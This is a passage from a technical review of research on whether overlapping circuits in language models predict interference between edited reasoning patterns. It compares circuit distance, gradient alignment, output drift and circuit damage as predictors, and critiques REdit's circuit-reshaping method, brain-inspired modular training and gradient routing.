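They also found that the model's internal representations of old subjects drifted by about 5% during training with random identifiers and 11% with city-like names. Adding a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version held the drift with city-like names near 5%, and the model forgot much less. A penalty on how far the weights moved did not give the same benefit.

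### Related concepts that compete or help

Related concepts can interfere when a model learns them together. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of real concepts with invented ones, so the model had to learn ordinary relations, such as what an animal can do, for an unfamiliar word. They trained the model on each target concept along with 100 others that were closely, moderately or weakly related to it in meaning.

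In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the correct completion for the target concept was 57.5% with closely related companions, 67.2% with moderately related ones and 75.9% with weakly related ones. The order was the same in three larger models, with differences of 7 to 12 percentage points between closely and weakly related companions. The effect remained when the descriptions of the related concepts had no words in common, so similar wording can't fully explain it.

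Yao and colleagues traced each concept's circuit with EAP-IG and measured how much the circuits' edges overlapped using the Jaccard index. Overlap was more consistently moderate between closely related concepts, and generally lower and more varied between less related ones. This fits the Circuit-Interference Law, but the groups of concepts they compared differed in meaning as well as circuitry. They didn't show that a pair with more overlap interfered more than an equally related pair with less overlap.

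Their experiments on different types of knowledge had the opposite result. Learning category relations, such as that a dog is an animal, improved later learning of synonyms and antonyms by 63.74%, measured by the score of the correct answer and compared with a model first trained on unrelated biographies. Learning about properties and uses first also helped the model learn categories much more than the reverse. A symmetrical circuit distance can't explain this difference.

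The researchers then examined how the circuit for the second type of knowledge depended on what the model had learned first, by comparing it with the circuit that formed after training on biographies. The less similar the two circuits were, the more the earlier training had helped, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across 20 ordered pairs. Earlier learning can therefore strongly influence a circuit and still help.

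### Bilingual models as a counterexample

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* that first languages close to English disrupted English grammar less than distant ones, so similarity does not always cause interference. They trained small GPT-2 models with 15 different first languages and introduced English after 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 training steps. From then on, the models received text in both languages.

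The researchers tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each bilingual model, they counted the pairs it got right and an English-only model got wrong, and separately counted the reverse. Unlike Δ, these counts distinguish gains from losses and don't let them cancel out.

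First languages whose syntax was further from that of English caused more losses. The rank correlation between distance and losses had a magnitude of 0.74 when English training began latest, but only 0.37, which was not statistically significant, when training on both languages started together. The contrast between syntactically close and distant languages was particularly clear in the later layers when a translation into the model's first language preceded the sentence. With German, French or Spanish, gains increased and losses decreased from layer to layer, while with Japanese, Korean or Thai, losses increased and gains remained low.

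Issam and colleagues looked for shared processing by identifying the neurons in each model that responded most strongly to grammatical English, then counting how many were the same in models with different first languages. When the models started learning English late, those whose first languages had similar syntax shared more of these neurons. After the researchers corrected for chance overlap between untrained models, the rank correlation between syntactic distance and shared neurons was as strong as −0.37. It was close to zero when the models learned both languages from the start and saw no translations.

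Similar languages therefore went with both more neural overlap and less disruption. This isn't a direct test of the Circuit-Interference Law, because the researchers measured overlap between separately trained models with two different first languages, not between the first language and English inside one model. They also related overlap and disruption each to syntactic distance, but didn't correlate them with each other. The study is strong evidence that similar tasks can help one another, but only indirect evidence that shared neurons are the reason.

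### What overlap predicts for reasoning patterns

Overlap makes training on one task more likely to affect another, but whether the effect is good or bad depends on what each task requires from the shared parts. SQuAD and CoQA both require the model to find an answer in a passage, so training on one helps the other. Related concepts have similar descriptions but need different completions, so they interfere with each other when the model learns them together. Languages with similar grammar often favour the same choice between two sentences.

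The same distinction should apply to logic problems. An edit that corrects the model's answers on modus tollens could also raise accuracy on the version with an extra "or", which has the same correct label, but lower it on denying the antecedent, even if the circuits overlap equally in both cases. Lei and colleagues' measure would count both effects as interference.

One could test whether the effect of circuit overlap depends on the correct labels by splitting the pairs of patterns into those with the same label and those with different labels, then checking how the signed change in accuracy varies with circuit distance in each group. If overlap goes with gains when the labels match and losses when they differ, making the circuits of all different patterns more distinct would reduce useful transfer as well as damage. It would then be better to separate only the circuits of patterns that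 need different answers.

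## Reasons to doubt overlap as a predictor, and its rivals

Circuit overlap can predict interference only if tracing finds parts of the model that matter more for one task than for others. There is evidence that tracing often doesn't find such parts, at least when the circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

### Components that every task uses

Li and Subramani traced circuits in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", choosing the right name to complete a sentence, answering multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and answering easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark.

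For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they picked the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. The task's circuit contained every component that they had picked for at least half of the examples. They then set the outputs of one circuit at a time to zero and measured the model's accuracy on each task. The specificity gap for a task is

gap = (accuracy lost by removing its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by removing the other five circuits)

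If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. The table gives the average gap and a measure of consistency, which is the typical share of one example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
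| Specificity gap, single neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Consistency, heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Consistency, single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Circuits made of whole components were therefore much the same from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit did hardly more harm than removing another task's. The larger gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points, compared with between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three models. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied greatly between examples.

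Much of the overlap consists of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task.

The near-zero gap for EAP-IG partly reflects the size of the circuits. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of components for a single example included 20 to 24 of them on average. Removing that many MLP blocks would ruin performance on almost any task, so a large gap was very unlikely. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Their evidence is also weak for the task most like propositional logic. The models scored 57 to 88% on Boolean expressions, where guessing gives about 50%, and removing the Boolean circuit did little more harm than removing random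 components.

Lei and colleagues' best reply would be that they compare weighted edges, whereas Li and Subramani compare sets of components. Suppose two edges have weights of 10 and 1 in one circuit, and 1 and 10 in another. Both circuits contain both edges, so the unweighted Jaccard distance is 0, but the weighted distance is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Overlap can also predict interference even if circuits aren't fully separate, as long as it is greater for pairs of tasks that interfere more. In Li and Subramani's results, the circuits for the two sets of science questions overlapped most, with a Jaccard index of 0.76 to 0.96.

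This reply is limited because an edit to a shared MLP block can disturb two patterns even if they use the block through different edges. Comparing neurons would be closer to the weights that an edit changes. But Lei and colleagues average only ten instances per pattern, and if neuron circuits are as inconsistent as those in the table, an average of ten might be mostly noise.

### Different tracing methods find different circuits

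Li and Subramani traced circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits for different tasks overlapped more when the same method was used, with an average of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. The choice of tracing method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Even on a single example, the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.36.

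Some of this disagreement may come from the direction of patching. Li and Subramani took RelP's coefficients at the altered prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring a clean signal, while EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of the two prompts. The difference matters when components can substitute for each other, as when either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring either head in the altered run repairs the answer, so both appear important, but removing only one from the clean run changes nothing, so neither appears important. Both results are correct, but they would produce different circuits.

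Overlap can be useful even if both methods are wrong about some components. If one method gives three pairs of patterns overlaps of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two sets of overlaps rank the pairs in the same order and would correlate equally well with interference. Li and Subramani's main contrast, between components and neurons, also held with both methods.

This defence is untested for reasoning patterns, because Lei and colleagues computed all their distances from EAP scores. Researchers could test whether the Circuit-Interference Law depends on the tracing method by tracing the same patterns with EAP-IG and RelP and plotting interference against each set of distances. They would not have to repeat the edits.

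### Interference in one direction

Interference between two tasks may be stronger in one direction than the other, which circuit distance cannot capture because it is symmetrical. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, give an example from GPT-2. They identified MLP neurons that were more active on one kind of task than on neutral text, and multiplied their outputs during inference. Amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by a factor of 2.5 reduced fluency in poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic.

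Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers. A change in layer 8 affects everything the later layers compute, including the processing of poetry in layer 21, but a change in layer 21 can't affect layer 8. On this account, the harm depends on where two circuits overlap as well as how much they overlap.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Before any amplification, the model assigned correct arithmetic answers a probability of only 0.3 to 2.6%. If the researchers measured the effect on arithmetic by this probability, it could hardly have fallen. They report elsewhere that the arithmetic intervention had almost no effect on poetry or coding, and they don't reconcile this with the drop in fluency. Multiplying a neuron's output by 2.5 is also a much cruder change than a few steps of gradient descent.

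The gradient dot product is symmetric, so there is reason to expect that a small gradient descent edit to either pattern will affect the other similarly, unless the two patterns differ in curvature, confidence or the size of the edit.

Lei and colleagues could measure the asymmetry, because they have interference scores for both directions. If editing one pattern changes accuracy on a second by 10 points, and editing the second changes accuracy on the first by 2, the best prediction from any symmetrical distance is 6 for both, which is off by 4 each time. Averaging these errors over all pairs would give an upper limit on how well circuit distance could predict interference.

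A directed measure of overlap might be a better predictor. Suppose circuit i has 100 edges, circuit j has 20, and they share 10. The Jaccard index is 10/110, or 0.09, in both directions. But the shared edges make up half of circuit j and only a tenth of circuit i, so an edit to i might harm j more than an edit to j would harm i. A directed measure still wouldn't account for the order of the layers unless it gave more weight to shared edges near the input.

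### Where a behaviour happens and where to edit it

An older objection comes from factual editing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared two measurements for each of 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. The first was the tracing effect at each layer, from the corrupt-and-restore test behind ROME: how much of the correct answer's probability returned when they restored the representations around that layer. The second was how well ROME could change the fact by editing that layer, which they scored as

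(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there.

Causal tracing barely helped to predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13). Tracing also did little to predict how well the edit carried over to paraphrases or how much it disturbed facts about similar subjects.

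ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

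They think tracing shows where the model carries information, while an editor needs to know where a change would be most effective. An edit in one layer can apparently override information that the model adds in other layers.

Later results are mixed. Wang and colleagues successfully edited rules at layers chosen by a similar test, which suggests that tracing can help, although some of the gain may have come from editing two groups of layers separately. In the experiments on amplifying mathematical circuits, restricting training to the diagnosed components made little difference to accuracy.

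Lei and colleagues can reply that they use circuits to predict side effects, not to decide where to edit. Finding the best place to edit one pattern is a different problem from predicting which other patterns the edit will harm.

This answers the objection only in part. If an edit can correct modus tollens by overriding it from layers outside its circuit, the harm to another pattern depends on how much that pattern uses the edited layers. The overlap between the two original circuits might then be a poor guide to the harm. A LoRA edit that adapts every layer is especially likely to work this way. Measuring the overlap between the weight update and the other pattern's circuit would be more direct, but it can be done only after the edit.

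### Gradient alignment

The dot product of two problems' gradients, introduced earlier to explain the conflict between generality and locality, doesn't require a circuit. Unlike circuit distance, it also indicates whether training on one problem will help or harm the other.

The main evidence from language models concerns the ripple effects of factual edits, which are the changes an edit should cause in answers that depend on the edited fact. If an edit changes a person's country of residence, for example, the model should also change its answer about the capital of the country they live in. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) introduced GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients for the original fact and a related one. Higher similarity went with better ripple effects across several models, editing methods and measures of success. Similarity was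 low in cases where ripple effects failed, including negated statements and questions in another language. The paper presents this as a correlation and doesn't claim that gradient similarity causes the ripple effects.

For reasoning, GradSim between instances of the same pattern should predict generality, and GradSim between instances of different patterns should predict locality. But cosine similarity ignores the gradients' lengths, so it doesn't reflect how much less a training step affects a confident answer than an uncertain one. The plain dot product keeps this information.

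Neither version accounts for curvature, so gradient alignment should work best for short edits with low learning rates and for patterns the model is unsure about.

### Drift in the model's outputs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that one can predict forgetting from how much training changes the model's outputs on the new task. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

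drift = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y|x) ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability for output y, and π(y|x) is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose a model initially gives True, False and N/A probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. One edit changes them to 0.07, 0.55 and 0.38, and another to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both edited models answer False, but the drift is 0.05 for the first and 1.83 for the second.

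Shenfeld and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers supplied by others. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model in Lei and colleagues' main experiments, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. With reinforcement learning, scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task, while supervised fine-tuning often lowered them substantially.

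One study compared possible predictors of forgetting in a small network that had learned to sort images of digits into odd and even and to classify images of clothing. The study trained the network further on the digits and measured what it forgot about the clothing. A curve based on drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while no measure of change in weights or internal activations explained more than 58%. The study didn't test circuit overlap or gradient alignment.

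They also manipulated drift directly. The network could label an even digit with any even number, so many sets of labels were equally correct. The researchers calculated the set that required the least drift and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a correlation, although it comes from the small network.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a weaker relation between drift and forgetting in language models, where a curve fitted to drift explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across several models, training methods and datasets, and more drift didn't always mean more forgetting. That correlation corresponds to 27% of the variation for a straight line, so it isn't directly comparable with the 71% from the curve.

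The advantage of reinforcement learning may not carry over to problems with one-word answers. It depends on having many correct outputs, so that training can favour those the model is already likely to produce. If the only correct output is "False", the simplest form of reinforcement learning rewards the same answer that supervised fine-tuning would supply.

Drift also has only one value for each edit. It might predict that a strong edit to modus tollens will do more harm than a weak one, but not which other patterns the edit will harm. Circuit distance differs between pairs of patterns, but a distance measured before the edit is the same whether the learning rate is 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The two measures may therefore explain different parts of the variation in interference, and combining them could predict it better than either alone.

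### Damage to circuits

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a May 2026 study, challenged the idea that drift is enough to explain forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that model with reinforcement learning. They report that the second model retained more of its earlier abilities than the first, even though its outputs had drifted further from the original model's. They suggest that reinforcement learning protected the original circuits better.

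To find the circuits, they trained a number between 0 and 1 for every attention head, which set how much of the head's output came from an altered question. Training increased the probability of the altered question's answer while penalising using too many heads. The selected heads formed the circuit.

| | Heads in the circuit | Share of all heads | Original circuit's heads that remain | Expected by chance |
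|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 297 | 51.6% | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 46.0% | 52% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning | 296 | 51.4% | about 68% | 51% |

The last column gives the overlap expected if the new circuit were a random set of heads of the same size. This expected overlap is high because each circuit contains about half the heads in the model. About 5 points of the 16-point difference between the two methods could come from circuit size alone. The rest still favours reinforcement learning, but the supervised model's overlap with the original is only 6 points above chance. This could mean that supervised fine-tuning rearranged the circuit almost completely, or that the tracing method gives unstable results. Tracing the original model twice with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report such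 a test.

Another problem is that Rojas Nunez and colleagues traced only the circuits for answering chemistry questions, which is the new task. They didn't trace the circuits behind the abilities affected by forgetting, such as common-sense reasoning and following instructions. Preserving the chemistry circuit might still correlate with preserving those abilities.

The results don't clearly contradict the law proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues either. That law concerns drift on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues say they measured drift on the tasks that test retention. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't give their figures for drift or forgetting, so readers can't check how large the discrepancy is. Their study tested one model, and its circuits included no MLP blocks, so it gives a reason to investigate circuit damage further but not to prefer it to drift as a predictor.

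### An experiment to separate the predictors

The four measures differ in ways that a well-designed experiment could use.

| Measure | Available before the edit? | Can differ between patterns after the same edit? | Separates help from harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient dot product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output drift on the edited pattern | No | No | No |
| Circuit damage | No | Yes, if traced for each pattern | No |

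Lei and colleagues' setup would be a good starting point. The test would record the signed change in accuracy and in loss for every ordered pair of patterns, then check how well each measure predicts those changes. If ContextHub's Level 3 contains 48 templates, as the sample size implies, there are 48 × 47 = 2,256 ordered pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each template appears in 94 of them, so the test should fit the predictors on some templates and evaluate them on pairs made entirely from others.

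Good predictions wouldn't show whether circuit distance or gradient similarity reflects the cause of interference, since similar reasoning patterns probably have both similar circuits and similar gradients. One could separate the two measures by training two copies of the model on the same modus tollens problem with different labels. One copy would be trained to answer False, which is correct, and the other to answer N/A, which is deliberately wrong but is the correct answer to a denying-the-antecedent problem. The circuits traced before the edit are the same in both cases, so circuit distance predicts that the two edits will interfere equally with the denying-the-antecedent problem.

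Gradient alignment predicts that the two edits will have opposite effects on the second problem. Suppose the model initially gives each label a probability of 1/3 on both problems, training changes only the final layer, and the dot product of that layer's inputs on the two problems is 1. The gradient dot product is then −1/3 when the edit trains the model to answer False, and +2/3 when it trains the model to answer N/A. Training on False should therefore raise the loss on the second problem, and training on N/A should lower it by about twice as much. This test keeps the wording, the logic and the circuits constant, unlike a comparison between pairs of patterns that happen to have the same or different labels.

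A further test would separate the effect of drift from that of shared components. Two separate edits would correct modus tollens, one by training only components that the denying-the-antecedent circuit relies on heavily, and the other by training an equal number of weights in similar components that the circuit hardly uses. Both edits would continue until they produced the same drift on held-out modus tollens problems. Accuracy on denying the antecedent should then fall equally in both cases if drift alone determines the damage, but more in the first if shared components also matter. Repeating the test with circuits from EAP-IG and RelP would show whether the result depends on the tracing method.

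## Separating circuits before the edit

If shared circuits cause interference, separating them before the edit could reduce it. REdit, the method of Lei and colleagues, does this in a circuit-reshaping stage before it edits the model with LoRA. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead map the relevant circuit already in the model and adapt it so that the model can use an edited fact in multi-step reasoning.

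### A circuit that gradient descent can change

A circuit can't serve directly as a training target, because an edge is either in it or not. Suppose the cut-off is a weight of 0.30. Raising an edge's weight from 0.28 to 0.29 leaves the circuit unchanged, while raising it past 0.30 adds the whole edge at once. Gradient descent needs a quantity that responds to every small change. Lei and colleagues therefore drop the cut-off, treat the weights of all the edges as one long vector w, and divide it by its length:

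w̃ = w / ‖w‖

The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two circuits use every edge in the same proportions. The earlier examples (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) have a similarity of 1, although their Jaccard distance was 0.5. For (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 4), the similarity is 12/(√20 × √24) = 0.55.

Because computing power is limited, each vector used during reshaping averages the attributions of only two problems, compared with ten in the interference tests, which makes it noisy. Suppose the attributions for each problem combine a part shared by all problems with the same pattern and an equally long part specific to that problem, perhaps due to its medical vocabulary, and that all these parts are perpendicular. Two vectors for the same pattern would have a similarity of 0.91 if each averaged ten different problems, but 0.67 if each averaged two. Reshaping can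 raise this similarity by shrinking the problem-specific part, which should also help generality.

### The contrastive loss

The training program compares the vectors in groups. One vector, the anchor, might come from two modus tollens problems. The positive comes from two other modus tollens problems, and the negatives come from other patterns. If s₊ is the anchor's similarity to the positive and s₋ its similarity to a negative, the loss for that anchor is

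−ln [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))]

where the sum covers all the negatives. This is the InfoNCE loss, a standard way of teaching a network which items belong together. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities, and Lei and colleagues set it to 1.

If the anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to the positive and 0.5 to a single negative, the exponentials are 2.2255 and 1.6487. The fraction is then 2.2255/3.8742 = 0.5744, and the loss is 0.554. The last two columns of the table show how fast the loss falls as the gap between the similarities widens, which is the pressure to separate the circuits further.

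| Similarity to positive | Similarity to negative | Loss (τ = 1) | Pressure (τ = 1) | Pressure (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.371 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.12 | Almost 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the pressure continues after the two patterns stop sharing anything. In the third row, it is still 63% as strong as in the first. The loss is lowest when the similarity to the negative is −1, which means the edges that help with one pattern hinder the other. This can happen because w includes edges with negative weights. Such opposition would be bad for locality, since strengthening those edges to correct modus tollens could harm the other pattern. A lower temperature would almost stop the pressure once the similarity reached zero.

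With a single negative, the loss depends only on the gap between the two similarities. It is the same for 0.8 and 0.5 as for 0.5 and 0.2, so training could lower it even while modus tollens problems became less similar to each other, as long as their similarity to the other pattern fell faster.

The loss also treats every other pattern as a negative, so it pushes plain modus tollens away from the version with an extra "or" as readily as from denying the antecedent. A simple change to the method would be to exclude patterns that might help each other from the negatives.

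### Gradients of gradients

An attribution is the change in an edge's signal multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that signal. To alter the attribution, the training program must compute how this gradient changes with the model's weights, which requires a second derivative.

Suppose a signal z passes through a part of the model with one weight θ, and the score is s = θ²z. The signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. The gradient of s with respect to z is θ², so the edge's EAP score is −θ² and its weight in the circuit is w = θ². To reduce w, the program must compute the derivative of w with respect to θ, which is 2θ. If θ is 3, w is 9 and this derivative is 6. The program therefore differentiates s twice, first with respect to z and then with respect to θ.

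In a real model, the program can do this by backpropagating through an earlier round of backpropagation, which means keeping the intermediate results of both in memory. This avoids building the full table of second derivatives, which would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries for 3 billion weights. Each step still takes much more computation and memory than an ordinary training step, partly because the loss with one negative needs three vectors, each from two problems, and each problem has a clean and an altered prompt.

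A version that needs less computation would treat the gradient as fixed and learn only from changes in the signals, not from changes in how strongly later components respond to them. Lei and colleagues don't mention second derivatives or say whether they used this simplification.

### The two training loops

Lei and colleagues wanted reshaping to help with patterns that it hadn't included, so they adapted Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm from 2018. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it will do better on new ones. Each iteration of REdit has two stages:

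1. *Inner loop.* The program samples two contrastive groups and treats each as a task. For each task i, it starts from the current weights θ and takes five gradient steps at a learning rate α, under two constraints that protect existing abilities. The result is a set of task-specific weights, φ_i.
2. *Outer loop.* It moves the model's weights towards the average of the task-specific ones: θ ← θ + η × average of (φ_i − θ).

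Averaging favours changes that the tasks share. If one task changes two weights by (3, 2) and another changes them by (3, −2), the average change is (3, 0).

Ordinary training on a batch of tasks has the same advantage. Taking several inner steps can add another, if each step uses different problems. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients for two sets of problems. The second step starts from weights that the first has already moved, and averaged over both possible orders, the total movement is approximately

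φ − θ ≈ −α(g₁ + g₂) + ½α² ∇(g₁·g₂)

The last term moves the weights towards a point where the two gradients have a larger dot product, so learning from one set of problems helps more with the other.

Lei and colleagues describe the effect as aligning gradients across tasks, but each inner loop in their printed algorithm stays with one task, so this term can align gradients only within that task. It should help with new instances of the same patterns more directly than with new patterns. If all five steps reuse the same problems, there are no gradients from different problems to align.

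The experiments don't show how much the loops help with new patterns. Reshaping on 20 to 80% of the patterns improved later edits to the remaining ones, but the only comparison was with a model that had no reshaping. In a separate test, removing the meta-learning lowered generality by 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points, and at two of the three levels this difference was within the variation between runs. Results from the smallest training sets are also hard to interpret. If Level 1 has only six patterns, 20% is one or two patterns, and a single pattern would have no negatives, so its contrastive loss would always be zero.

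### The printed learning rates

Reshaping took 200 iterations of about a minute each on four A100 GPUs, or roughly 13 GPU-hours in total. The reshaped model can then be the starting point for many separate edits.

The published equation can't produce the reported results with the published settings. Lei and colleagues give both α and η as 10⁻⁶. Each inner step would move the weights by a millionth of the gradient, and the outer update would keep only a millionth of the change made by the inner loop. One iteration would move the weights by 5 × 10⁻¹² times the average gradient, and all 200 iterations together would move them by 10⁻⁹ times the average gradient.

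Rounding would erase nearly all of this. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so an update would leave such a weight unchanged unless its gradient were close to 200. The 16-bit formats often used for language models are coarser still. Using Adam for the inner steps wouldn't solve the problem, because Adam would typically move each weight by about 10⁻⁶ per step, and the outer update would still keep only a millionth of that.

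Reshaping changed the model's circuits and accuracy, so the actual procedure must have differed from the equation with these settings. The outer loop may have passed the difference θ − φ to Adam as if it were a gradient. Each weight could then move by about 10⁻⁶ per iteration, or up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ in total, which is 1% of a weight of 0.02. Alternatively, the outer rate may have been much larger. Checking the update rule in the released code would help anyone repeating the experiment, because the two versions could differ greatly in how far they move the model.

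### Did the circuits separate?

Lei and colleagues used silhouette scores to compare pairs of circuits from the same pattern with pairs from different patterns. Each pair is a point, and its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other points in its own group and b is its average distance to the points in the other group. Reshaping improved the scores for circuit distance, for interference and for the two combined, across several sets of patterns. The researchers show the scores in a chart without stating their values.

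The score can rise without the circuits of different patterns moving apart. Suppose two same-pattern pairs have circuit distances of 0.2 and 0.3, and two different-pattern pairs have distances of 0.4 and 0.5. The score for the same-pattern pair with distance 0.2 is (0.25 − 0.1)/0.25 = 0.6. If the different-pattern distances grow to 0.8 and 0.9, the score rises to 0.85. If the different-pattern distances stay the same and both same-pattern distances become 0.2, the score rises to 1.

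The case study of two patterns gives more direct evidence of separation. After reshaping, almost none of the overlap between their circuits remained, and the first pattern's circuits were more consistent across different sets of problems. However, the study covers only one pair of patterns, and an edge just below the cut-off is excluded from a circuit even if the model still relies on it.

It is also unclear how much the model's processing changed along with the measurements. Lei and colleagues measured the circuits with EAP, whose scores they had just trained the model to change. An EAP score includes the signal from the altered prompt, so training could lower the contrastive loss by changing how the model handles the recall question rather than the inference. Using real activation patching instead of EAP, on problems not used in reshaping, would be a fairer test. So would removing each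 circuit and measuring accuracy, as Li and Subramani did. If the circuits have separated, removing the one for modus tollens should lower accuracy on other patterns less than it did before reshaping.

The changes in interference are evidence, independent of EAP, that reshaping altered how the model responds to edits. However, REdit's protections may account for some of these changes.

### Brain-inspired modular training

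An older method encourages modularity throughout a network without specifying which tasks to separate. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, called it brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), because long connections between biological neurons cost energy and space. They gave every artificial neuron a position and added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|

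In this formula, w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term penalises the neurons' bias values. A weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum if the connection has length 3, but 0.5 if it has length 1. Training therefore removes connections that contribute little and keeps the rest short. Every 200 steps or so, the program also tries swapping the positions of neurons in the same layer, along with their connections. A swap can bring neurons that work together closer to each other without changing the network's output.

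Liu and colleagues trained one small network to calculate two formulas with no variables in common, and it split into two parallel modules. In another experiment, the three target outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². The network calculated each square once and reused it. This sharing is a problem for reasoning editing, because changing the neuron for x₁² would affect all three outputs. The penalty discourages duplicate calculations, so it encourages sharing where tasks have steps in common. REdit's contrastive loss discourages sharing even in those cases.

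Modules that look separate can also depend on one another. A network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of remainders) formed three distinct modules and answered every problem correctly. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%, because the network combined their outputs in something like a vote.

The penalty had little effect on performance in most of these experiments. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0% and stayed at 100% on three simpler classification tasks, although the error in fitting one formula became about 11 times as large. Liu and colleagues tested only small problems, including a two-layer transformer, and left open whether BIMT would work in a large language model.

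Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) makes circuits easier to find. Nainani used a small digit-recognition network and traced the neurons that detect circles and straight lines. In the table, a lower output difference means the circuit reproduces the whole network's output more closely, and a higher sparsity means it has fewer connections. The L1 penalty discourages large weights regardless of the distance between neurons.

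| Training | Output difference, circles | Sparsity, circles | Output difference, lines | Sparsity, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 0.864 | 7.12 | 0.864 |
| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 0.955 | 1.38 | 0.956 |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 0.986 | 1.33 | 0.984 |

The L1 penalty alone gave most of the improvement over ordinary training, and BIMT's further advantage in output difference for lines is well within the margin of error. Swapping neurons required about 1.5 times as much memory and made training much slower. Nainani didn't measure how much the circle and line circuits overlapped, so the experiment can't show that BIMT separates the circuits of different tasks.

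Lei and colleagues adapted BIMT to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then applied the same LoRA edits as in REdit. Locality at Level 1 was 61.5%, compared with 84.9% for LoRA alone. They attribute the drop to damage to the model's internal mechanisms, which is plausible because BIMT's penalty acts on weights throughout a trained model. But in Gemma-3-1B-IT, BIMT lowered locality by only 4 points at Level 1 and not at all at the other levels, so the damage isn't inevitable. It may depend on the strength of the penalty, which they don't report.

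### Choosing where a model learns

Another approach is to decide in advance which part of a network will learn from which examples. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies gradients by a mask during backpropagation. For each training example, the researcher assigns mask values to connections in the computational graph, usually 1 to let the gradient through or 0 to block it. For instance, modus tollens problems could update one group of MLP neurons, and problems about denying the antecedent could update another.

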